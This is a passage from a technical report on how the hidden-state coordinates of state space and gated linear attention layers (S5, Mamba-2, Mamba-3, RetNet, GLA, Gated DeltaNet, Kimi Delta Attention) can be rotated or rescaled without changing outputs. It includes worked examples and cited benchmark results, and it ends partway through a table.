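The random step sizes make the decay rates per step unequal, and the differences can be large. With a real part of −1/2, a step size of 0.1 gives a half-life of about 14 steps, and a step size of 0.001 gives about 1,386. The eight ListOps coordinates can therefore start with memories of very different lengths, even though they share one continuous rate.

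If the starting entries of B and C are independent draws from a normal distribution, rotating a group of coordinates with the same eigenvalue gives an equally probable start. No set of axes is therefore favoured over another until the initialization assigns each coordinate its own step size.

Smith and colleagues justify the separate step sizes by their effect on accuracy. In one comparison, they kept the state at 64 coordinates and replaced a single step size with 64. Accuracy rose on all six tasks of the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long sequences, by 3.03 percentage points on Image and by between 0.23 and 1.45 on the others. These models had only one block and so no repeated eigenvalues, so the gain cannot have come from breaking ties. More plausibly, as Smith and colleagues also suggest, having more random step sizes makes a poor initialization less likely.

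They also considered one step size for each block. That would have broken the ties just as completely, since each eigenvalue occurs only once in a block, but one step size per coordinate performed better.

### How training splits a tie

Suppose that a model does start with an exact tie, for instance an S5-style layer with repeated blocks and one starting step size. Training will usually break it. To see how, take a group with one input and one output, and let L be the training loss. The derivative of c_i a_i^k b_i with respect to a_i is k a^(k−1) c_i b_i. Adding up the effects on every output gives

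∂L/∂a_i = c_i b_i G, where G = Σ_t Σ_k (∂L/∂y_t) k a^(k−1) x_(t−k)

G is the same for every coordinate in the group, so the gradients differ only in the products c_i b_i. If the layer learns a rate instead of a decay factor, the chain rule multiplies every gradient by the same additional number.

In the running example, the two tied coordinates have products of 3 and 4. If the learning rate times G is −0.001, one step of plain gradient descent moves their factors from 0.9 to 0.903 and 0.904. In the rotated version, where the write entries are (5, 0) and the read entries are (1.4, −0.2), the products are 7 and 0. The same step moves the first factor to 0.907 and leaves the second at 0.9.

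The two versions had identical outputs before the update but not after it. If we count only the change in the decay factors, the group's response to an input ten steps back rises from 2.44 to 2.54 in the original model and to 2.64 in the rotated one. To first order, the size of the change is proportional to the sum of the squared products, which is 25 in the original model and 49 in the rotated one. These sums can differ because the outputs before the update determine only the sum of the products, which is 7 in both models.

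This dependence on the axes arises because A must stay diagonal. If the layer had a full transition matrix, the gradient for the tied block would be G times the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is c_i b_j. For the original model, that matrix has the rows (3, 4) and (3, 4). The full gradient would rotate with the model, as the gradients for B and C do, so the two versions would still be rotated copies of each other after an update. A diagonal layer keeps only the diagonal entries, here 3 and 4, and a rotation changes those entries.

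Once the decay factors differ, each timescale is tied to one of the axes the model happened to start with. If the hidden state had been rotated at initialization, the model would have ended up with different timescales rather than a rotated version of the same ones.

With several inputs and outputs, G becomes a matrix and the gradient for coordinate i becomes c_i^T G b_i. Coordinates with equal decay rates but different write and read vectors generally get different gradients, so their decay rates also become unequal.

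Two equal decay factors stay equal during training if their coordinates also have identical write and read entries, because all their gradients are then identical and gradient descent keeps the coordinates as exact copies. Random starting values for B or C rule out such copies. Equal products of the write and read entries are not enough to keep the decay factors equal. Some rotation of the example gives both coordinates a product of 3.5, so the first step leaves the decay factors equal, but that step also changes B and C, and the products generally differ afterward.

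The optimizer affects the speed of the split. Smith and colleagues train with AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. This makes the first update almost the same size for every factor with a nonzero gradient, so only the sign of c_i b_i matters. Coordinates with products of 3 and 4 would at first move together, while coordinates with products of 3 and −4 would separate at once.

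Weight decay shrinks parameters towards zero, which could make distinct decay factors equal again. Mamba stores the logarithm of each rate, so shrinking these logarithms towards zero would pull every rate in a channel towards 1. The lrnnx code exempts them from weight decay. S5 stores its step sizes as logarithms, which creates the same risk, and Smith and colleagues generally apply no weight decay to the step sizes or the eigenvalues.

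Some evidence suggests that training does not erase the starting eigenvalues. Smith and colleagues compared starting S5 from HiPPO-N with starting it from random Gaussian or random antisymmetric matrices on Path-X, whose sequences are 16,384 steps long. S5 reached 98.58% accuracy with HiPPO-N but never did better than guessing with the other two starts. If training could easily move the eigenvalues wherever the task needed them, the choice of start should have mattered less. This evidence is indirect because the comparison doesn't track whether individual coordinates keep their timescales.

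### Nearly equal decay factors

After the first update in the example, the two factors are 0.903 and 0.904. They are no longer equal, but the fractions of an input that the two coordinates retain never differ by more than about 0.004. Whether this difference matters depends on how long the model must retain inputs.

Write the two factors as exp(−r_1) and exp(−r_2), with r_2 larger than r_1, and let ρ be the ratio r_2/r_1. The gap between the retained fractions starts at zero, grows, and then closes again as both coordinates forget. Setting its derivative to zero shows that it peaks after ln(ρ)/(r_2 − r_1) steps, at a height of

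(1 − 1/ρ) ρ^(−1/(ρ−1))

The height depends only on the ratio of the rates. For ratios close to 1 it is roughly (ρ − 1)/e, where e is about 2.718. Two pairs of factors give these gaps:

| Steps since the input | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.99 and 0.989 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| 69 | 0.252 | 0.034 |
| 95 | 0.238 | 0.035 |
| 300 | 0.047 | 0.013 |

The first pair differs most after about 69 steps, by 0.25. The second never differs by more than about 0.035.

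These gaps determine how soon a rotation causes a noticeable error. Suppose an input of 1 goes entirely into the coordinate with decay factor 0.99, and the output reads only that coordinate. If we rotate it by 45 degrees with a coordinate whose factor is 0.98, and keep only the diagonal of the new transition matrix, both coordinates decay by a factor of 0.985 per step. The output is then wrong by 0.005 after one step, 0.045 after ten and 0.149 after eighty. If the second factor is 0.989 instead of 0.98, the error never exceeds 0.018. A rotation could therefore pass a test on short sequences but clearly fail on longer ones.

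Both pairs occur in Mamba's starting values. Rates of −1 and −2 with a step size of 0.01 give factors of 0.990 and 0.980, and rates of −10 and −11 with a step size of 0.001 give 0.990 and 0.989. For neighbouring rates −n and −(n + 1), the height of the peak is (n/(n + 1))^n/(n + 1):

| Neighbouring rates | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| −1 and −2 | 0.250 |
| −2 and −3 | 0.148 |
| −4 and −5 | 0.082 |
| −8 and −9 | 0.043 |
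| −15 and −16 | 0.024 |

The slowest coordinates of a channel start with clearly different memories, while the fastest are close to interchangeable. Changing the step size does not alter this pattern, because it multiplies both rates in a pair by the same number and so preserves their ratio ρ. It only changes when the two memories differ most. For rates −1 and −2, this peak comes after about 7 steps at a step size of 0.1 and about 693 at 0.001. When the step size varies from token to token, as in Mamba, the peak comes when the step sizes since the input add up to ln(ρ) divided by the difference between the two rates.

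S5's random step sizes also leave some decay rates nearly equal. Two step sizes drawn from the usual range are within 10% of each other about 4% of the time. In a layer with 16 blocks, each eigenvalue has 16 copies, which form 120 pairs, so about five pairs should start that close.

Oscillation makes such pairs easier to distinguish because their phases drift apart as well as their sizes. With the ListOps eigenvalue of −0.5 + 0.866i, a 10% difference in step size produces a maximum gap of about 0.07, twice what it would be without oscillation. The gap grows with frequency, so copies of a coordinate that oscillates quickly can separate clearly, while copies of one that oscillates slowly remain almost interchangeable.

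## Mamba-2's single decay rate per head

A Mamba-2 head has only one decay factor at each token, so its state coordinates always share a decay rate, and the freedom to change their basis lasts throughout training. In S5, random step sizes give the tied coordinates different decay rates before training starts, and training would usually separate any rates that were still equal.

### From a diagonal matrix to one number

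In Mamba, every channel has its own step size and its own N decay rates. In Mamba-2, all N coordinates of all P channels in a head share one decay factor, a_t. Dao and Gu typically set P to 64 or 128. A head with P = 64 and N = 128 multiplies all 8,192 numbers in its state by the same a_t, where Mamba could use 8,192 different factors. The factor still depends on the input because a_t = exp(Δ_t a), where a is the head's learned negative rate and Δ_t is a step size that the layer computes from the current token.

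Mamba's algorithm updates each coordinate separately, so it cannot use the matrix-multiplication units of modern GPUs. Dao and Gu's algorithm, which can use them, cuts the sequence into chunks. Within a chunk of Q tokens, one matrix multiplication takes the dot product of every read vector with every write vector and produces a Q by Q table. The algorithm then multiplies each entry by a single number, the decay between the two tokens. If the N coordinates had different decay factors, each would need its own Q by Q table of decays, and the single matrix multiplication would become N elementwise products.

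The new algorithm runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's. Mamba's running time also grows in proportion to N, while the new algorithm slows down much less as N increases, so larger states became practical. Mamba used 16 coordinates per channel, and Lahoti and colleagues train their Mamba-2 models with 128.

But having a single decay rate makes each head less expressive. If B and C are constant, a head's response to an input k steps back is always a multiple of a^k. The response 0.9^k − 0.5^k from this report's first example needs two heads, one for each factor, and a later operation that subtracts their outputs.

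Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 6.09 on the Pile, a large text collection, against 6.22 for a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. But Mamba-2 had the larger state, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing a decay factor. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-2 does worse than Mamba when both use the same resources for inference, which depend mainly on the size of the state. If so, each number in Mamba-2's state contributes less to performance, and its lower perplexity comes from having many more of them.

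### The attention form

A head consists of P copies of the one-input recurrence, and *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a blog post on Mamba-2's successor, points out that these copies share a_t, B_t and C_t. We can stack their states as the rows of a P by N matrix H_t and their inputs as a vector x_t of length P:

H_t = a_t H_(t-1) + x_t B_t^T

y_t = H_t C_t

The term x_t B_t^T is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row p and column n is the p-th input times the n-th entry of the write vector. The step size that multiplies the input is part of B_t here. If the state starts at zero, unrolling the two equations as before gives the output:

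y_t = Σ_(s≤t) (a_t … a_(s+1)) (C_t^T B_s) x_s

Each output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs. The weight from token s to token t is the product of the decays between them times the inner product C_t^T B_s. When s = t, there are no decays to multiply, so the weight is C_t^T B_t.

Attention has the same structure, with C_t as the query, B_s as the key and x_s as the value. Standard attention applies a softmax to the inner products, which makes the weights positive and sum to one. Mamba-2 omits the softmax and multiplies the inner products by the decays instead. If every a_t equals 1, the formula becomes plain linear attention. Other layers add different kinds of gates to linear attention.

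The coordinates of the state appear in this formula only inside C_t^T B_s. If we replace B_s with T B_s and C_t with T^-T C_t, where T is any invertible N by N matrix, then T cancels, as shown earlier. This holds no matter how the decays change from token to token.

### A two-token example

For example, suppose a single channel has N = 2 and a = 0.5. The write vectors are B_1 = (1, 0) and B_2 = (0, 1), the inputs are 3 and 4, and the read vector for the second token is C_2 = (1, 1). After the first token, the state is (3, 0). At the second token, it halves to (1.5, 0) and (0, 4) is added, so the output is 1.5 + 4 = 5.5. In the attention form, token 1 has weight 0.5 × 1 and token 2 has weight 1, which gives the same output, 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5.

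The table repeats the calculation after a rotation by 45 degrees, and after a shear that adds the second coordinate to the first.

| | Original | Rotated | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_1 | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (1, 0) |
| B_2 | (0, 1) | (−0.707, 0.707) | (1, 1) |
| C_2 | (1, 1) | (0, 1.414) | (1, 0) |
| State after token 1 | (3, 0) | (2.121, 2.121) | (3, 0) |
| State after token 2 | (1.5, 4) | (−1.768, 3.889) | (5.5, 4) |
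| Output | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In the original version, coordinate one stores the first token and coordinate two stores the second. In the rotated version, both coordinates contain some of each token. In the sheared version, coordinate one already equals the output. All three versions compute the same function, but a researcher who looked at single coordinates would describe each version's memory differently.

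By contrast, the same rotation would change the output of a Mamba channel with diagonal decay factors of 0.5 and 0.9 from 5.5 to 6.7.

Sharing a decay factor also prevents training from splitting a tie between decay factors. The derivative of the output with respect to the decay factor at the second token is C_2^T h_1, where h_1 is the state after token 1. The two coordinates contribute 3 and 0 to this derivative in the original version, and 0 and 3 in the rotated version. A layer with two separate factors would use these contributions as separate gradients, so the two versions would diverge during training. Mamba-2 adds the contributions, and their sum is 3 in any coordinates, so the gradient for a head's decay factor does not depend on the choice of axes.

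### Why the tied coordinates are not redundant

In a time-invariant channel with one input and one output, hidden-state coordinates that share a decay rate are equivalent to a single coordinate. This doesn't hold in Mamba-2, where C_t^T B_s can differ for each pair of tokens.

To see this, continue the two-token example with two more tokens whose inputs are zero. They read with C_3 = (1, 0) and C_4 = (0, 1), and the decay factor is still 0.5. The weights on the first two inputs are:

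| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at token 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output at token 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

The output at token 3 is a quarter of the first input, and the output at token 4 is a quarter of the second. No recurrence with a single coordinate can do this, whatever its decay factors, because its state after token 2 would be one number that combines the two inputs, and both later outputs would be multiples of that number.

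The table of weights has rank two. Dao and Gu give the general rule for the matrix of weights from every input to every output of one channel. In a model with N state coordinates, any block of this matrix that lies on or below the diagonal has rank at most N. Conversely, any matrix with this property comes from some recurrence with N coordinates. If a block reaches rank N, as the table above does for N = 2, no smaller state could replace the N tied coordinates.

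The state therefore stores associations, with each input x_s stored along the direction B_s. As long as the write vectors are linearly independent, each input has a read vector that retrieves it alone. An N-dimensional space has only N independent directions, so later tokens have to reuse them. Suppose token 3 in the example had an input of 5, written along (0.6, 0.8). The state would become (3.75, 6), and reading with (1, 0) would return 3.75, made up of 0.75 from token 1 and 3 of interference from token 3. Changing the basis would not remove this interference, because it would leave every inner product the same.

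Dao and Gu tested this kind of storage with multi-query associative recall, a synthetic task in which a model sees many key-value pairs and must then supply the value for each key it is shown. Their sequences were up to 1,024 tokens long and contained up to 256 pairs. Raising N from 16 to 64 and then to 256 consistently improved Mamba-2's accuracy, so additional coordinates add memory even though they all decay together. Mamba-2 also did much better than Mamba when both had N = 16, which is surprising because Mamba-2's decay is less expressive. Dao and Gu do not know which part of the architecture is responsible.

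### One change of basis per group of heads

A Mamba-2 layer has many heads. Each has its own inputs and decay factor, but by default they all share the write vector B_t and the read vector C_t. Dao and Gu also describe a version that divides the heads into groups, each with its own B_t and C_t.

This sharing determines how many independent changes of basis the layer allows. Suppose one head in a group used a matrix T_1 and another used T_2. The first would need the write vector T_1 B_t and the second would need T_2 B_t, but the layer supplies the same vector to both, so the two products would have to be equal at every token. If the write vectors span all N dimensions, this forces T_1 = T_2, so each group has one T.

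The rotation works even when the heads in a group decay at different speeds. If a second head receives the same inputs as in the two-token example but has a decay factor of 0.8, its state after token 2 is (2.4, 4) and its output is 6.4. The 45-degree rotation changes that state to (−1.131, 4.525), and reading it with the rotated C_2 gives 6.4 again. Factors of 0.5 and 0.8 within one vector would rule out this rotation, but here they belong to separate vectors that each shrink uniformly.

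The common T also means that some comparisons between heads stay true after any change of basis. For example, all the heads in a group write along the same direction at each token, so a claim such as "these two heads store this token along the same direction, but the second keeps it longer" holds even though the entries of that direction are arbitrary.

Engineers choose the number of groups partly for practical reasons. When they split a large layer across several GPUs, giving each GPU at least one group lets it compute its own write and read vectors without waiting for the others. Take a layer of the size that Lahoti and colleagues use in models with 1.5 billion parameters. It has 4,096 channels in 64 heads of 64, a state size of 128 and 524,288 numbers in its state. The freedom on the key side depends on the number of groups:

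| Groups | Parameters of the invertible maps | Parameters of the rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 8,128 |
| 8 | 131,072 | 65,024 |
| 64 (one per head) | 1,048,576 | 520,192 |

The default has the least freedom of the three and performed best in Dao and Gu's tests. Among models with about 125 million parameters and 24 heads per layer, the one with shared B and C reached a perplexity of 11.66, against 12.06 for one with separate vectors for every head. The separate vectors used so many parameters that the second model had only 15 layers instead of 24, so the result supports sharing only when model size is fixed.

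These counts cover only the recurrence. Mamba-2 also passes B_t and C_t through a short convolution and SiLU, an elementwise activation function, which limit T further.

### The value side

So far T has mixed the columns of H_t, which are the key side. The rows, which correspond to the P channels of the head, also share the decay factor. Multiplying the first equation by an invertible P by P matrix S gives

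S H_t = a_t (S H_(t-1)) + (S x_t) B_t^T

The recurrence keeps its form if S also multiplies the input x_t. The output then becomes S y_t, so a later operation has to undo S to recover the original result. This doesn't work in general for Mamba, because its channels have different step sizes and decay rates.

A second channel can be added to the two-token example, with inputs 1 and 2 where the first channel has 3 and 4. The rows of H_2 are then (1.5, 4) and (0.5, 2), and the outputs are 5.5 and 2.5. If both S and T are rotations by 45 degrees, the rows become (−0.5, 1.5) and (−2, 4). The rotated read vector gives 2.121 and 5.657, and undoing S restores 5.5 and 2.5. The rotations change all four entries of the state, so no single entry has a fixed meaning as "the content of channel one under key one."

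In a head with P = 64 and N = 128, the decay shrinks all 8,192 numbers in the state by the same factor, so it commutes with any invertible linear map on them. Such a map has about 67 million parameters. But each token also adds an outer product to the state, and most of these maps would turn an outer product into a matrix that isn't an outer product. When P and N differ, the only invertible linear maps that send every outer product to another outer product are those that replace H with S H T^T. For one head on its own, these maps have 64² + 128² − 1 = 20,479 parameters. We subtract one because doubling S and halving T leaves S H T^T unchanged.

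Each head has its own inputs, so each can have its own S. In the 64-head layer above, specifying S for every head takes 262,144 parameters if S can be any invertible map, or 129,024 if it must be a rotation. On the key side, T cancels between B and C inside the layer, but on the value side, the weights that produce x_t have to apply S and the weights that receive y_t have to undo it. Mamba-2 has elementwise operations on both paths.

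### Rotating pairs in Mamba-3

Mamba-2's decay factor lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the old state but not change its direction. This makes some simple tasks hard, such as parity, which means determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A natural solution is to rotate a two-dimensional state by 180 degrees at every 1 and leave it unchanged at every 0.

Mamba-3 makes such turns possible. It divides the N coordinates into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that depends on the current token. For one channel,

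h_t = a_t R_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

where R_t is a matrix with a 2 by 2 rotation for each pair along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As mentioned earlier, Lahoti and colleagues move these rotations into B and C, which leaves a purely scalar transition. The attention form shows why the outputs stay the same. The weight from token s to token t is

C_t^T (a_t R_t) … (a_(s+1) R_(s+1)) B_s

Because each decay is a single number, it commutes with the rotations, and all the decays can move to the front. What remains is R_t … R_(s+1), which turns each pair by the sum of its angles since token s. Let Q_t = R_t … R_1 be the total rotation up to token t. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so R_t … R_(s+1) = Q_t Q_s^T, and the weight becomes

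(a_t … a_(s+1)) (Q_t^T C_t)^T (Q_s^T B_s)

This is Mamba-2's attention form with the write and read vectors, B and C, rotated. According to *Mamba-3 Part 2*, the alternative was to rewrite the low-level GPU code to handle a rotating state. With the rotations moved into B and C, the layer only has to keep a running sum of the angles and rotate each pair of entries by that sum. In transformers' rotary position embeddings, by contrast, the angles depend only on a token's position.

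Both methods give the same output in the two-token example. Suppose that R_1 leaves the state unchanged and R_2 rotates it a quarter turn clockwise. The first method rotates the state directly, from (3, 0) to (0, −3). Halving this and adding (0, 4) gives (0, 2.5), and reading with (1, 1) gives 2.5. The second method doesn't rotate the state. It instead rotates B_2 and C_2 anticlockwise, to (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). The state is then (1.5, 0) + (−4, 0) = (−2.5, 0), and the output is again 2.5.

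The rotation can be moved out of the transition only if both coordinates of a pair have the same decay factor. If the factors were 0.9 and 0.5, the result would depend on whether the decay or the rotation was applied first. Different pairs could have different factors and the rotation could still be moved out, but then the decay between two tokens would not be the single number that the fast algorithm requires.

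On parity, Lahoti and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 160 symbols and tested them on strings of 256. Mamba-3 reached a scaled accuracy of 100%. Mamba-2 scored 0.9%, Mamba-3 without rotations 2.3%, and Mamba-3 with fixed rotation angles 1.6%, all no better than guessing. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) found the same pattern. It also tested a control that replaced the rotations with transitions that link the two coordinates of a pair but do not oscillate. The control scored about 3%, so the benefit comes from the rotation and not merely from linking the coordinates.

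As explained earlier, rotations at different angles remove most of the freedom to change basis. T can mix two pairs only if they turn by equal angles at every token, or by exactly opposite ones. Otherwise it can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For a group with N = 128, the key side then compares as follows:

| Transition | Parameters of the invertible maps | Parameters of the rotations |
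|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, all decay rates different | 128 | 0 |
| One decay factor (Mamba-2) | 16,384 | 8,128 |
| One decay factor, each pair with its own angle (Mamba-3) | 128 | 64 |

Mamba-2's recurrence applies the same decay to all 128 coordinates, while Mamba-3's groups them into 64 planes, each with its own response to the input. A plane as a whole can have a meaning, but the two axes within it are arbitrary, as with the complex coordinates of S4D.

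Mamba-3's other changes to the recurrence don't change this count. The layer adds part of the previous token's write to the state along with the current one, but it only multiplies each write by a number, which commutes with T. One variant writes several outer products per token, and the same T multiplies all of their write vectors. Each head also adds its own learned biases to B and C, and these biases can absorb T. However, the layer also normalizes B and C, which restricts T further.

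The count assumes that the pairs in a trained model rotate. If several pairs had angles close to zero at every token, a map could mix all their coordinates with little error, just as it can mix coordinates with nearly equal decay factors. Liang and Song set the angles to zero in blocks of consecutive layers in trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy fell substantially on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from the preceding passage, but changed little on recalling facts. Trained models therefore rely on the rotations. But the experiment removed every angle in a layer at once, so it does not show how many pairs rotate enough to be distinct.

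## Scalar and per-dimension gates in gated linear attention

"Gated linear attention" is the name of both a family of layers and one architecture in that family, usually shortened to GLA. Mamba-2, another member, has a single decay factor per head, so any invertible matrix can mix its key-side coordinates. GLA has a separate decay factor for each key-side coordinate, which rules out such mixing. GLA's value-side coordinates can still be mixed as freely as Mamba-2's, so whether a gated linear attention layer has a privileged basis depends on both the layer and the side of the state.

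### Linear attention without decay

Linear attention drops the softmax and weights each earlier token by the inner product of a query and a key, usually after applying a function to both. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the layer works well without that function and without dividing by the sum of the weights.

This simplified layer is Mamba-2's recurrence with every decay factor set to 1:

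H_t = H_(t-1) + x_t B_t^T

y_t = H_t C_t

The transition is the identity, which commutes with every matrix, so any invertible T can mix the key side and any invertible S can mix the value side. The older version of the layer divides the output by z_t^T C_t, where z_t is the running sum of the keys. T cancels in this inner product too, so the division doesn't restrict the choice of T or S.

The drawback is that the state never decays. Later layer designs add decay and differ in how many separate decay factors each head has.

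### RetNet's fixed decay and rotating keys

*Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts from a recurrence whose full transition matrix A is the same at every token. It diagonalizes A, with diagonal entries γe^(iθ), and absorbs the change of basis into the weights that produce the queries and keys. This is the similarity transform again, used here to design a layer. To get RetNet, the paper then replaces the separate magnitudes γ with one number per head but keeps the separate angles θ.

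The decay factors do not depend on the input, and training does not change them. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the eight heads' factors range from 1 − 1/32 to 1 − 1/512, so an input's effect halves in about 22 tokens in the fastest head and about 350 in the slowest.

The angles remain as a rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of key and query coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position. As in Mamba-3, the state itself only shrinks, but the layer can generally produce the keys transformed by T only if T commutes with these rotations.

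If all the angles differ, T can only rotate and rescale each plane separately. A RetNet head with 256 key-side coordinates has 128 planes, so an invertible T has 256 free parameters, compared with 65,536 without the encoding. If T must be a rotation, it has 128, compared with 32,640 without the encoding.

Some of these planes are hard to tell apart in practice. In the usual rotary scheme, the angles range from 1 radian per token down to 1/10,000. If RetNet uses this scheme, about one plane in nine turns by less than 6 degrees over the 350 tokens it takes for an input's weight to halve in the slowest-decaying head. A map could mix those planes with little error over that span, and the other heads decay faster.

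The encoding also seems to add little to a layer that already has decay. Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, tested it on TNL, another layer with a fixed decay factor for each head. With 1.45 billion parameters, TNL reached a loss of 2.547 with the encoding and 2.552 without it. Dropping the encoding would therefore probably raise the loss only slightly, and it would restore the full key-side freedom.

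### GLA's gate

The most general gate would multiply every entry of the state by its own input-dependent factor. Computing these factors with a plain linear map would take a very large number of weights. In a GLA model with 1.3 billion parameters, the input vector has length 2,048 and each of the four heads has 256 key-side and 512 value-side coordinates, so a single head's gate would need about 268 million weights.

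A cheaper option is to multiply a key-side factor by a value-side factor. Yang and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments but found only a marginal improvement over key-side factors alone, so GLA sets the value-side factors to 1. Its recurrence is

H_t = H_(t-1) Diag(α_t) + x_t B_t^T

Yang and colleagues write the state transposed, with the key side as rows, but the operation is the same. Column n of H_t holds everything stored under key-side coordinate n. Every entry in that column is scaled by the n-th entry of α_t, because the value side has no decay of its own.

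The gate comes from the token's input vector u_t:

α_t = σ(W_2 W_1 u_t + b)^(1/16)

W_1 reduces the input to 16 numbers, W_2 expands them to one number for each key-side coordinate, and b is a learned bias. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Taking the sixteenth root moves the result towards 1, which slows forgetting. If the input to σ is 0, the decay factor is 0.958 and the memory halves every 16 tokens. An input of 3 gives 0.997 and a half-life of about 228 tokens, while an input of −3 gives 0.827 and a half-life of less than four tokens.

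A small example shows how the two sides differ. Token 1 writes the values (3, 1) with the key (1, 1). Token 2 has the gate (0.5, 0.9) and writes the values (4, 2) with the key (0, 1). The layer then reads with the query (1, 1).

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Value side rotated by 45 degrees, outputs rotated back | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Key side rotated by 45 degrees | 9.4 | 3.8 |

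In the original model, the first key-side coordinate retains half of its contribution from token 1 and the second retains nine tenths, so the token's total weight is 1.4. Rotating the key side moves the whole key into the second coordinate, so all of token 1's contribution is multiplied by 0.9 and its weight becomes 1.8. Rotating the value side doesn't affect these weights.

With per-dimension gates, the weight from token s to token t is the sum over n of C_(t,n) B_(s,n) times the product of coordinate n's gates between the two tokens, so each key-side coordinate decays separately. Yang and colleagues derive a parallel form of GLA using the moving change of basis described earlier, which shifts the decay into the keys and queries. The keys can then become extremely large, so the method uses logarithms within small blocks of tokens and ordinary matrix multiplication between blocks.

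### When two of GLA's key-side coordinates could mix

Two key-side coordinates in GLA could still mix if their gates agreed at every token. Since σ is strictly increasing, its inputs for the two coordinates would have to be equal for every possible layer input. Unless the layer inputs all satisfy a common linear equation, the two coordinates must then have identical rows in W_2 W_1 and identical biases. If W_1 has full rank, their rows in W_2 must be identical too. This gives 17 equalities for each pair, which a random initialization will practically never satisfy and the layer does not enforce.

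The LayerNorm step before the layer subtracts the mean of the inputs, so they satisfy one linear equation. Two different rows of W_2 W_1 could therefore give equal gates only if they differed by a multiple of one particular vector. That vector would lie in the span of the 16 rows of W_1 only by coincidence.

Sixteen numbers are enough to distinguish the 256 key-side coordinates of a head. Even one number s would be enough, because the gates σ(s) and σ(2s) are equal only when s is zero, and T has to work at every token, including those where s is not zero.

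Gates can still be close without being equal. If the input to σ stays at 0 for one coordinate and at 0.2 for another, the fractions of an old input that the two retain differ most after roughly 25 tokens, by about 5 percentage points. The sixteenth root delays this maximum without changing its size, as does a smaller step size in Mamba.

If no two gates are always equal, the only key-side changes of basis that preserve the form of GLA's recurrence are those that rescale or reorder the coordinates. On the value side, any invertible linear map preserves it.

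*Gated Slot Attention for Efficient Linear-Time Sequence Modeling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate gate to each memory slot rather than to each key dimension. Each head has 64 slots, and each slot stores a key vector and a value vector. All the coordinates within a slot share its gate. The recurrence therefore fixes the slots but not the coordinates within them. Any invertible map can mix the coordinates of the stored keys, and another can mix those of the stored values.

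### Adding the delta rule

Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention both shrink the old state and then correct it. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) gives the two updates side by side. Gated DeltaNet first computes a decayed state with one factor per head:

K_t = a_t H_(t-1)

Kimi Delta Attention gives each key-side coordinate its own factor:

K_t = H_(t-1) Diag(α_t)

The correction is the same in both layers:

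H_t = K_t + β_t (x_t − K_t B_t) B_t^T

The decayed memory returns the value K_t B_t for the current key. The layer uses the difference between this value and the new value x_t to correct what is stored under that key, and β_t sets the size of the correction.

This comparison depends on the lengths of the keys and the angles between them. Suppose the memory holds the value 3 under the key (1, 0), and the new key is (0.6, 0.8). The memory returns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first leaves the old key unchanged but turns the new one into (1.4, 0.8), so the memory would return 4.2. The delta rule takes inner products of keys, which an additive layer never does. Only orthogonal maps preserve all such products, so the delta rule allows only orthogonal changes of basis.

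In Gated DeltaNet, T can be any orthogonal map on the key side. In Kimi Delta Attention, T must be orthogonal and also commute with the gate. If no two coordinates have gates that are always equal, T can only flip the signs of coordinates. Kimi Delta Attention's recurrence therefore fixes the scale of each key-side coordinate, which GLA's does not. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that the update reduces to Gated DeltaNet's when all the entries of α_t are equal.

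Neither layer restricts the value side. An invertible S multiplies both x_t and K_t B_t, so it multiplies their difference as well.

### The recurrences compared

Yang and colleagues also list mLSTM and Gated Retention, which have one input-dependent factor per head, like Mamba-2, and HGRN2 and RWKV-6, which have key-side gates like GLA's. The table groups the layers with one factor per head as scalar-gated linear attention. It covers only the recurrences. Its groupings assume that separate gates are not always equal, and they do not account for relabelling.

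| Layer | Gate | Key-side freedom | Value-side freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | One fixed factor per head | Any invertible map; with the rotary encoding, only rotating and rescaling each plane | Any invertible map |
| Mamba-2 | One input-dependent factor per head | Any invertible map, common to all heads that share B and C | Any invertible map |
| Scalar-gated linear attention | One input-dependent factor per head | Any invertible map | Any invertible map |
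| GLA | One input-dependent factor per key-side coordinate | Rescaling each coordinate | Any invertible map |
| Gated DeltaNet | One input-dependent factor per head, plus the delta rule | Any orthogonal map | Any invertible map |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One input-dependent factor per key-side coordinate, plus the delta rule | Flipping signs | Any invertible map |

With 128 key-side coordinates, the allowed maps have 16,384 continuous parameters in Mamba-2, 8,128 in Gated DeltaNet, 128 in GLA and none in Kimi Delta Attention. RetNet with its rotary encoding also has 128. Half of these are rotations, while all of GLA's are rescalings.

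The value side is free in all six, but some newer layers restrict it too. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) replaces β_t with two vectors, an erase gate for the key side and a write gate for the value side. *Muir* (2026) notes that the layer also has a separate decay factor for each channel. A value-side map S would have to commute with the write gate, which generally leaves only rescalings of individual coordinates. A control version of Gated DeltaNet-2 with the same number of parameters, but one vector for both gates, did worse on every reported metric. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also replaces β_t with a vector and reports better overall language-modelling and long-context results than Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

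### Measured gains from separate gates

Designers add separate gates because they improve predictions. Yang and colleagues trained versions of a 340-million-parameter model on 7 billion tokens and changed only the gate:

| Gate | Training perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.21 |
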